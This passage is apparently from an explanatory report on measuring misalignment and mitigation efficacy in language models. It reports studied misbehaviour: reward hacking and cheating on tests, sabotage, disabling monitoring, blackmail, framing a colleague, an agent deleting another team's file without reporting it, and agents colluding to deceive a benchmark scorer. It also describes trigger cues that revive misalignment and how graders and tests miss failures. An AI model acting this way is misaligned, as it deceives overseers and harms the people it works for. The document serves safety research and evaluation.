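A mitigation can also target the wider misbehaviour that follows when a model learns to reward hack. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn to hack in coding environments from the company's own training. The models then sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious actors in tests unrelated to the hacks.

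The Anthropic researchers then gave these models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where a model works on a task with some independence. The training's efficacy was therefore about 100% in chat and as little as 30% elsewhere. Using the 30% figure, and assuming a model was equally misaligned in both settings beforehand, the training's overall efficacy would be 93% for a product with 90% chat use and 65% for one split evenly between chat and agents. This is fairly close to all-or-nothing protection that covers only chat, although the agentic contexts did get some benefit.

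*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) lists three mitigations that worked in those experiments: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack, but emergent misalignment fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

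Outside researchers could not check these results directly, because the models and training environments are private. In March 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) described a reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, the prompt described three possible hacks. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and other documents describing the hacks (synthetic document finetuning).

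Most models learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed varied between seeds and between tests. In one test, the model plays a trading assistant that can gain influence by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo, trained identically except for the seed, did this in 65% and 39% of cases. With a larger Olmo model, one seed did this more often than the other (25% versus 15%), but less often disrupted a planned monitoring system in a second test (9% versus 15%).

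The institute's results for inoculation prompting were unclear. The researchers trained the smaller Olmo model once with each of six prompt variants, and inoculation prompts led to the most misalignment on those two tests. Results differed by as much as 26 percentage points between seeds, so one run per prompt is weak evidence that the method fails. The result is still a reason not to assume the 75–90% figure holds for other models.

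Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result again when they trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable programming tasks, without describing the hacks in advance. Both models learned to hack frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before starting. On the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, both scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that hacking was terrible and evil, but this had almost no effect. Because the baseline rate is near zero, a mitigation's efficacy against emergent misalignment is meaningless for these models, though the mitigation might work on others.

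### A mitigation that changed opinions but not behaviour

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether a developer could inoculate a model before any training that teaches it to reward hack. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portray reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong.

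The documents changed what the models expressed. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking, kept to that view when challenged, and approved more of their own hacks. Someone who tested only their stated opinions would have concluded that the inoculation had worked. After learning to hack, however, these models were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompts did work in the same environment, producing misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

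The study is also a good example of treating the training run as the unit of analysis. Jose and Stastny trained four hacking models with the documents and five without, and gave each model a single misalignment score averaged over ten measures. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without, so the groups did not overlap. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, the observed split gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest possible with nine runs.

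The documents alone made the model worse on the test about disrupting a monitoring system, so part of the difference was present before the models learned to hack. Leaving that test out weakens the result only slightly, to a p-value of 0.016. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between hacking and bad character that they were meant to break. The estimated efficacy is negative in this setting, but they tested one model and one environment, and they think more or better documents might work.

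### Matched questions with and without a cue

Chat and agentic tests differ in many ways, so we can't tell from a gap between their results what triggers the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested for conditional misalignment more directly. They asked the same model each question both plainly and with a cue, which was some feature of the data that had taught the model to misbehave. They also gave the cued questions to models without that training, to check that the cue alone did not cause the misbehaviour.

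In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a collection of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poison, while the other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for one bored on a road trip. None of these questions is about cooking, so the misbehaviour had spread beyond recipes, but among these questions it appeared only in those related to fishing or the sea.

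The insecure-code experiments use eight standard questions, with 100 answers to each from every trained model. The cue is the instruction to put the answer inside a code template. Mixing in only 10% helpful conversation was enough to make GPT-4o look safe, with fewer than 0.4% of its answers misaligned on the plain questions. With the template, 25.0% were. The main results are:

| Training | Model | Plain questions | With a cue | Cue |
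|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions | The sea or fishing |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Code template |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversation | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% | Code template |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% | Code template |
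| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% | Mention of a class |

Raising the share of helpful conversation in the training data from 10% to 80% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour with the template cue only slightly, from 25.0% to 22.3%. For some questions, the rate was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code, so an average over eight questions can fall while the answers to one of them get worse.

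Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results for GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone, which allow a rough estimate of efficacy. That model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt evoked coding. Against those baselines, mixing in 10% helpful conversation had an efficacy of at least 98% on plain questions and about 62% with the coding cue. The prompts may not match exactly, so these estimates are approximate, especially the second. Still, protection is nearly complete in one group of contexts and only partial in another, so it is neither purely leaky nor purely all-or-nothing. The standard questions all fall in the first group.

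Benign training after the insecure code reduced misalignment much more than mixing benign data in with it. With the template, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 0.41% after 10,000 helpful conversations, compared with 25.0% for the mixture containing 90% insecure code. This looks more like leaky protection, since the later training reduced misalignment with and without the cue, but some remained when the cue was present. Most of the eight questions had little or no remaining misalignment, but two had a substantial rate.

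The last row of the table covers a dataset that earlier researchers had considered safe, in which users ask for insecure code for legitimate reasons, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it had passed the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues added to those questions a sentence about preparing class materials and a closing note that the request was for legitimate purposes only. Seven GPT-4.1 models trained on the dataset then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so a cue that triggers misaligned answers in one model may be harmless in another trained on the same data.

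### Inoculation prompts as triggers

An inoculation prompt is part of the training data, so it can become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler without naming him, plus 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format, which the evaluation also used. Models trained on this data without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time.

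The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When evaluated with no instruction, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time. Inoculation failed in one of the remaining three, which the researchers excluded from further analysis. When they restored the training instruction, the other nine claimed to be Hitler almost 100% of the time.

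Inoculation lowered the rate from 31% to nearly zero in one context and raised it far above 31% in another. The increase is less alarming than it sounds, because the training instruction invites an odd persona. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate, as did some instructions that shared only a few words with the original. Results again varied widely between seeds. When models were told to be funny when roleplaying, the share of answers in which they claimed to be Hitler ranged from zero to 90%.

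The effect on broader misalignment was much weaker. In tests without an instruction, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but restoring the training instruction raised the rate to 13%. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. It later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

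These results seem to conflict with the 75–90% reduction at Anthropic. One reason is that the Anthropic researchers tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so their figure covers only contexts that lack the strongest known cue. Another is that their models learned from their own attempts, whereas the models in the experiments above learned from ready-made answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested this second difference by training GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt explaining that wrong answers were wanted. When the wrong answers came from another model, the original prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time. When they came from GPT-4.1 itself, the rate was 11.6%, and two similar test prompts no longer produced any.

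Training on a model's own answers reduced the number of cues that worked and roughly halved the effect of the one that remained. It also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it was not reliable across models.

Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. In a similar trivia experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% when the training answers came from a model that had not reasoned first, and 3.1% when the answers included their full reasoning. Most of that difference may have little to do with the reasoning text, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers used the reasoning model's answers but deleted the reasoning. The effect of the reasoning text is better measured by comparing 6.3% with 3.1%, which gives an efficacy of about 50% instead of 83%.

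### How much of the effect is inoculation

A model may tie what it learned to an instruction that was present in training but is absent from the test. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this effect conditionalisation, and argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that it explains part of the apparent success of inoculation. Even a fixed instruction unrelated to the misbehaviour, such as a statement about the planet Venus, can produce it.

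Researchers repeated seven published set-ups with irrelevant instructions alongside the real inoculation prompts. In several, an irrelevant instruction partly suppressed what the model would otherwise have learned. One such instruction significantly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. The real inoculation prompts often suppressed skills the researchers wanted to keep as well as the traits they wanted to avoid.

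Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that the model could not tie its behaviour to one phrase. The wanted skills usually came back, but so did much of the unwanted behaviour, and in the insecure-code set-up the rewording removed all the benefit of inoculation. This doesn't prove that the benefit came only from conditionalisation, because varied wording might also weaken real inoculation.

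The evidence is also limited because each result comes from a single training run, the models were small, and in one set-up irrelevant instructions had the opposite effect. Riché and Warncke think that real inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds, but say they can't determine the exact share. Their experiments suggest that a better baseline would be a model trained with an irrelevant prompt about as long as the inoculation prompt, like a placebo in a drug trial. A developer could calculate efficacy by comparing this model with one trained with the inoculation prompt. The usual comparison, with a model trained on no special prompt, doesn't separate the effect of inoculation from the effect of adding an irrelevant prompt.

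### Finding a cue that nobody knows about

Dubiński and colleagues knew what to look for because they had chosen the harmful data themselves. Their experiments were also small and artificial. They used supervised training on deliberately bad examples and did not test full reinforcement learning, so their rates should not be read as estimates for commercial models. The mechanism is still plausible for those models, because a large training set may well contain some bad examples, often in a format of their own, among many good ones.

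A developer who doesn't know about the bad examples would have to find the cue by luck or by a broad search. Suppose one in 1,000 prompts in real use contains it. Eight prompts drawn at random from real use would have only a 0.8% chance of including a cued one, and collecting 100 answers to each wouldn't raise that chance. Spreading the same 800 answers over 800 different prompts would raise it to 55%. But if the cue produced misbehaviour a quarter of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 18%.

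### Training close to the test

Developers can create a similar blind spot by training on situations that resemble their own evaluation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across these three tests.

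The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the bad option. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%, an efficacy of 32%. They then trained on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it was about 1%, an efficacy of about 95%.

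Yet training on these dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Protection was strong in contexts like the test and weak or absent elsewhere, so it looks all-or-nothing, with the test inside the protected part. This is the worst case for measurement because the rate on the test no longer represents the rate in other contexts, and the developer loses a warning sign while most of the danger remains. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

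In a quite different dataset, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this data improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. This data also gave the best overall result on the audit. Because the training data is so unlike the test, a low rate of misbehaviour on the test is better evidence that the improvement extends to other situations.

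Small changes in the recipe also mattered here. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the principles more closely. Leaving out that step raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%, barely better than no mitigation, even though both models could be described as trained on ethical advice.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge limits to the improvement. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it, and their audit covers a finite list of failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

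In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. They planned from the start to test the model on scenarios far from the training data. Over 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, an efficacy of about 97%. Because the tests were so broad, this is stronger evidence than a low rate on scenarios like those in training. But the average doesn't show whether the remaining failures are spread across many environments or come from a few where the training did almost nothing.

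## What can be concluded from counting failures

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks when working as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant of a scenario. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The test counts this as reward hacking, so its definition is broader than exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

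On a test of this size, a score of 0.8% means the model cheated only a few times. The precision of that score as an estimate of the model's true cheating rate depends on the number of runs and whether they are independent.

### Intervals for a small proportion

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of tests. Suppose for now that Astra's score meant 2 cheats in 250 independent runs. With $x$ failures in $n$ runs, the estimated rate is $\hat r = x/n$, and the interval in most introductory textbooks is

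$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

For 2 in 250, this gives −0.3% to 1.9%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. The formula assumes that the count varies symmetrically, following a normal distribution. That is reasonable for large counts, but a count near zero can vary much further upwards than downwards.

With no failures, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the model never fails. But a model that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without a failure. The supposed 95% interval therefore misses this model's true rate in at least 37% of tests.

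The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids the bell curve and works with the binomial distribution of the count $X$. Its upper end $r_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have a chance of only 2.5%. Its lower end $r_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more would:

$$P(X \le x \mid r_U) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \ge x \mid r_L) = 0.025$$

For 2 failures in 250, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.10% to 2.9%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are often a little wider than necessary.

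A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about the rate before the test. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, a common choice for testers who want the prior to have little influence. It acts like half a failure and half a clean run added to the data, so the updated distribution is

$$r \mid x \sim \text{Beta}\left(x+\tfrac12,\; n-x+\tfrac12\right)$$

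The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, which for 2 failures in 250 runs from 0.17% to 2.5%. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range, which can't be said of a confidence interval.

| Failures in 250 runs | Normal approximation | Exact | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.5% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 2 | −0.3% to 1.9% | 0.10% to 2.9% | 0.17% to 2.5% |
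| 10 | 1.6% to 6.4% | 1.9% to 7.2% | 2.1% to 7.0% |

By 157 failures in 250, which is 62.8%, the three methods agree to within about half a percentage point.

### When a test finds no failures

After a clean test only the upper limit is of interest, so testers usually put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. As shown earlier, $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-r)^n$. The upper limit is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

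$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a model has no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million tasks. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take more runs.

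A small test with no observed failures is compatible with a much higher failure rate than a large one. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks, and only one model never cheated under the ordinary prompt. If its 23 runs are treated as independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate is about 12%.

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 474,000 runs, and with two, about 630,000. Sampling methods that make failures more common in the test can reduce these numbers.

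A model that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 6 million.

The bound also depends on the developer reporting every test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 runs. A developer who tests 14 such models has a roughly even chance of seeing at least one with no failures, and would be wrong to apply the rule of three to that model without accounting for the other 13 tests.

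### Repeats of one scenario

Two runs of the same scenario have the same prompt, tools and temptation to misbehave, so their outcomes tend to agree. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly they agree. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

Suppose each scenario has $m$ runs and the outcome of a single run has variance $\sigma^2$. If the runs were independent, the number of failures in a scenario would have variance $m\sigma^2$. Correlation adds $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of runs. Dividing the total by $m\sigma^2$ gives the design effect, $D$, and dividing the number of runs by $D$ gives the effective sample size:

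$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

For 250 runs made up of 25 scenarios with ten repeats each:

| $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective runs | Approximate upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 45 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 11.3% |

A tester who sees no failures can't tell which row applies, because all the runs have the same outcome whatever $\rho$ is. The value of $\rho$ has to come from other data, such as results from an earlier model that did fail on the same scenarios.

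How much $\rho$ matters also depends on how the mitigation works. If context $c$ has a failure rate of $r_c$ and the average is $\bar r$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_c)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}$$

Under a leaky mitigation with the same baseline everywhere, $\rho$ is 0. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, where a tenth of contexts fail in 10% of runs and the rest never fail, $\rho$ is about 0.09. With 100 runs per context, this gives a design effect of 10, so 1,000 runs in ten contexts estimate the average rate about as precisely as 100 independent runs. A fixed number of runs therefore gives a more precise average when spread over many contexts with few repeats, but finding out whether protection is leaky still requires repeated runs in the same context.

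When agents can see one another's work, the cluster may be a whole team. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If $\rho$ were only 0.02 in such a network, the 256 agents would provide about as much information as 42 independent ones, and at 0.1, about as much as ten. Faisal recounts a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer. For estimating a rate, this incident counts as much closer to one event than to 1,200.

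Linked tasks raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Some tasks were separate, and others were in chains that imitate longer work. Tasks in a chain share a history, so it is safer to count each chain as one observation.

### What the Gray Swan ranking supports

The tracker's overview defines each score as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios, but doesn't give the total number of runs. Five runs per scenario would make 125, but 62.8% of 125 is not a whole number. A total of 250 would fit both 0.8% (2 runs with cheating) and 62.8% (157 runs), but not the 1.1% that Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Sol. A likely explanation is that scenarios have different numbers of variants but equal weight in the average. If so, 2 in 250 is only a convenient stand-in for Astra's actual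 counts.

Working scenario by scenario avoids the problem. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means that the 25 rates add up to 20%. Astra could have cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Sol's rates add up to about 7.5 percentage points more, which is roughly what one more instance of cheating would add in a scenario with ten to fifteen runs. This difference is too small to support the claim that Astra cheats less than Sol.

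If Astra did cheat in just one of the 25 scenarios, and those scenarios were a random sample from a larger set of tasks, the exact interval for the share of tasks in that set on which it would cheat in a similar test runs from 0.1% to 20%. Repeating the same 25 scenarios more times would do little to narrow this interval.

Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. The strength of the evidence that Astra is better than Opus 5.5 depends on the missing run count. If Astra cheated once and Opus 5.5 five times in 125 independent runs each, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.21. With 2 and 10 cheats in 250 runs each, the p-value is 0.04. Clustering would weaken both results, and the lowest of 20 scores is probably partly due to luck.

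The large gaps between models are much more reliable than the small ones. Even if each scenario counted as a single observation, the interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash would run from roughly 44% to 82%. The seven lowest scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. The ranking is good evidence that models near the top cheat less on these scenarios than models near the bottom, but it does not reliably order adjacent models.

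Gray Swan's test doesn't measure how well any developer's training worked, because it has no baseline rates. Astra's low score could come from a mitigation or from training that never taught it to cheat. Gray Swan does keep the test items private, which makes it less likely that a developer has trained a model on them.

The scores also apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. Rogero cites a METR report that the older Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, another set of tasks. Opus 5.5 may well do better on MirrorCode, but we can't conclude that from its 4.1% on different tasks.

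An interval accounts only for chance variation in which runs were sampled, and assumes the grader judged each run correctly. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the ordinary prompt, while an earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark had found it in 3.4%. The models, prompts and auditing differed, so an interval around 3.4% would not have been a sensible forecast of the later result.

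### Intervals on efficacy

Efficacy depends on two uncertain rates. The usual way to put an interval on it is to work with the logarithm of their ratio, whose random variation is closer to a bell curve than that of the ratio itself. With $x_0$ failures in $n_0$ runs without the mitigation and $x_1$ in $n_1$ with it, the standard error of the logarithm is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{x_0}-\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

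Kouremetis tested a mitigation that uses a prompt instead of training, but the arithmetic is the same. Each of three prompts had 506 runs. Cheating fell from 167 runs (33.0%) under the ordinary prompt to 43 (8.5%) under the harshest warning. The ratio of the two rates is 0.257, so the efficacy is about 74%. The standard error of the log ratio is 0.159, and multiplying and dividing the ratio by $e^{1.96 \times 0.159}$ gives a 95% interval for the efficacy of 65% to 81%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 43 remaining failures, since $1/43$ is the largest term in the variance. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 506 runs reuse 23 tasks and 22 models.

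Testing both versions on the same prompts can make the comparison more precise, because it removes the differences in difficulty between two sets of prompts. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that fail only without the mitigation, and $c$ the number that fail only with it. The standard error then becomes

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c}{x_0\,x_1}}$$

Suppose a mitigation reduces failures from 50 to 40 on 1,000 prompts, an efficacy of 20%. If each version is tested on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for efficacy runs from −20% to 47%, so the mitigation might increase failures. If both versions are tested on the same prompts and 38 prompts fail both times, then 12 fail only before the mitigation ($b = 12$) and 2 fail only after it ($c = 2$), and the interval narrows to 6% to 32%.

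The gain from pairing depends on failures recurring on the same prompts, and is almost nothing if they occur at random. It is also small when efficacy is high, because few failures are left to match. Even if every run that cheated under Kouremetis's harshest prompt had a matching cheat under the ordinary one, pairing would narrow the interval only to between 67% and 80%.

Matched runs also help locate the remaining failures. In the same study, four models cheated more when told not to, and cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. But with only 23 runs per model and prompt, one or two more cases of cheating by a single model could easily be due to chance.

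When no failures remain, the formulas break down because they divide by zero. A simple bound is still available if both versions have the same number of independent runs and failures are rare. With efficacy $E$, any given failure comes from the unmitigated version with probability $1/(2-E)$. If there were $f$ failures and all of them came from that version, the 95% lower bound on efficacy satisfies

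$$\left(\frac{1}{2-E}\right)^f = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; E = 2-20^{1/f}$$

Fifty failures before the mitigation and none after it support an efficacy of at least 94%. With ten failures before and none after, the lower bound drops to 65%, and with five it drops to 18%. With only four, the developer can't rule out that the mitigation does nothing. It is therefore hard to test a mitigation on a behaviour that was already rare, even if the behaviour disappears completely.

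### Very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft control software long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing can't establish the very low failure rates such software needs. A common target was one failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

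Butler and Finelli also considered building a system from several separately written programs, so that the others could outvote one that made an error. As with stacked mitigations, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Confirming independence to the required precision would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly.

AI developers rarely need to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and they can run many copies at once. For short replies, 300,000 runs may be practical. For agent tasks that take a day each, the same number of runs would total about 820 years of running time. The runs would also have to cover very many different contexts, or clustering would make them less informative.

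Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If a tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

$$P(\text{no failure in } s \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for $t$ hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another $t$ hours without one. Similarly, after 1,000 clean runs, the chance of another 1,000 is about 50%, and the chance of a clean million is about 0.1%. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low rates, puts these chances at about 71% and 3%. Both priors are supposed to have little influence, but they disagree by a factor of about 30 over the million runs because 1,000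 runs provide so little information about rates that low.

A stronger prior can support a stronger claim, but the claim then rests mostly on the prior. For 1,000 clean runs to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester's earlier evidence must be equivalent to about 299,000 clean runs. Someone who gives a model a 50% chance of being perfect, and treats all other rates as equally plausible, will be 99.9% sure it is perfect after 1,000 clean runs. That prior can be reasonable for a short program with a mathematical proof of correctness, but it is hard to defend for a language model, which samples its words from a distribution that rarely gives any word zero probability.

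Tests of a model's predecessor are a more realistic source of prior evidence, but a new model can behave very differently. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. A change of that size in the other direction would make a forecast based on the older model far too low. One remedy is to discount the old results. If the predecessor had 100,000 clean runs and the new model has 1,000, counting every run fully gives an upper bound of about 0.003%. Counting each old run as 1% of a new one gives 0.15%, half the bound from the new runs alone. The two bounds differ by a factor of 50, and the 1,000 new runs provide almost no evidence about which discount is right.

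## Missed and false detections

Confidence intervals do not account for mistakes by the grader, which is the model, program or person that decides whether a run contains the misbehaviour. A grader can miss real failures and flag clean runs. If a model rarely misbehaves, false detections can easily outnumber the real failures.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

A grader's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. If a share $r$ of runs are failures, the correctly flagged failures make up $r \cdot Se$ of all runs. The other $1-r$ are clean, and the grader wrongly flags a share $1-Sp$ of them. The flagged rate, $q$, is the sum of the two:

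$$q = r\,Se + (1-r)(1-Sp)$$

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of runs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99. Over 100,000 runs, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.08% of runs, almost eleven times the true failure rate. More than 90% of these flags are false, even though the grader correctly passes 99% of clean runs.

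A tester who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards. Collecting the terms in $r$ gives $q = r(Se+Sp-1) + (1-Sp)$, so

$$r = \frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening. It requires $Se + Sp$ to be greater than 1, so the grader must flag a larger share of failures than of clean runs. In the example, it gives 0.00079/0.79, which is the correct 0.1%.

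When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the tester believed that the specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, the same flagged rate would give an estimate of 0.23%. If the tester believed it was 98.9%, the estimate would be −0.03%, which is impossible. An error in sensitivity matters much less here. Assuming 0.7 instead of 0.8 would still give 0.11%.

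False flags also make a good mitigation look worse than it is. With this grader, a mitigation that cut the true rate from 10% to 0.1% would lower the flagged rate from 8.9% to 1.08%, so it would appear 88% effective instead of 99%. One that ended the behaviour would appear only 89% effective, because the grader would still flag 1% of clean runs.

Missed failures matter most when a test finds nothing. If a grader with sensitivity $Se$ flags none of $n$ runs, the rule of three applies only to the failures it can detect, so the upper bound on the true rate is about $3/(n\,Se)$. For 1,000 runs, this bound is 0.38% at a sensitivity of 0.8 and 0.75% at 0.4.

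### Estimating the grader's errors by human review

A tester can estimate both kinds of error by having people read some of the runs. Let $a$ be the share of flagged runs that the reviewers confirm as failures, and $b$ the share of unflagged runs in which they find a failure. Then

$$r = qa + (1-q)b, \qquad Se = \frac{qa}{r}, \qquad Sp = \frac{(1-q)(1-b)}{1-r}$$

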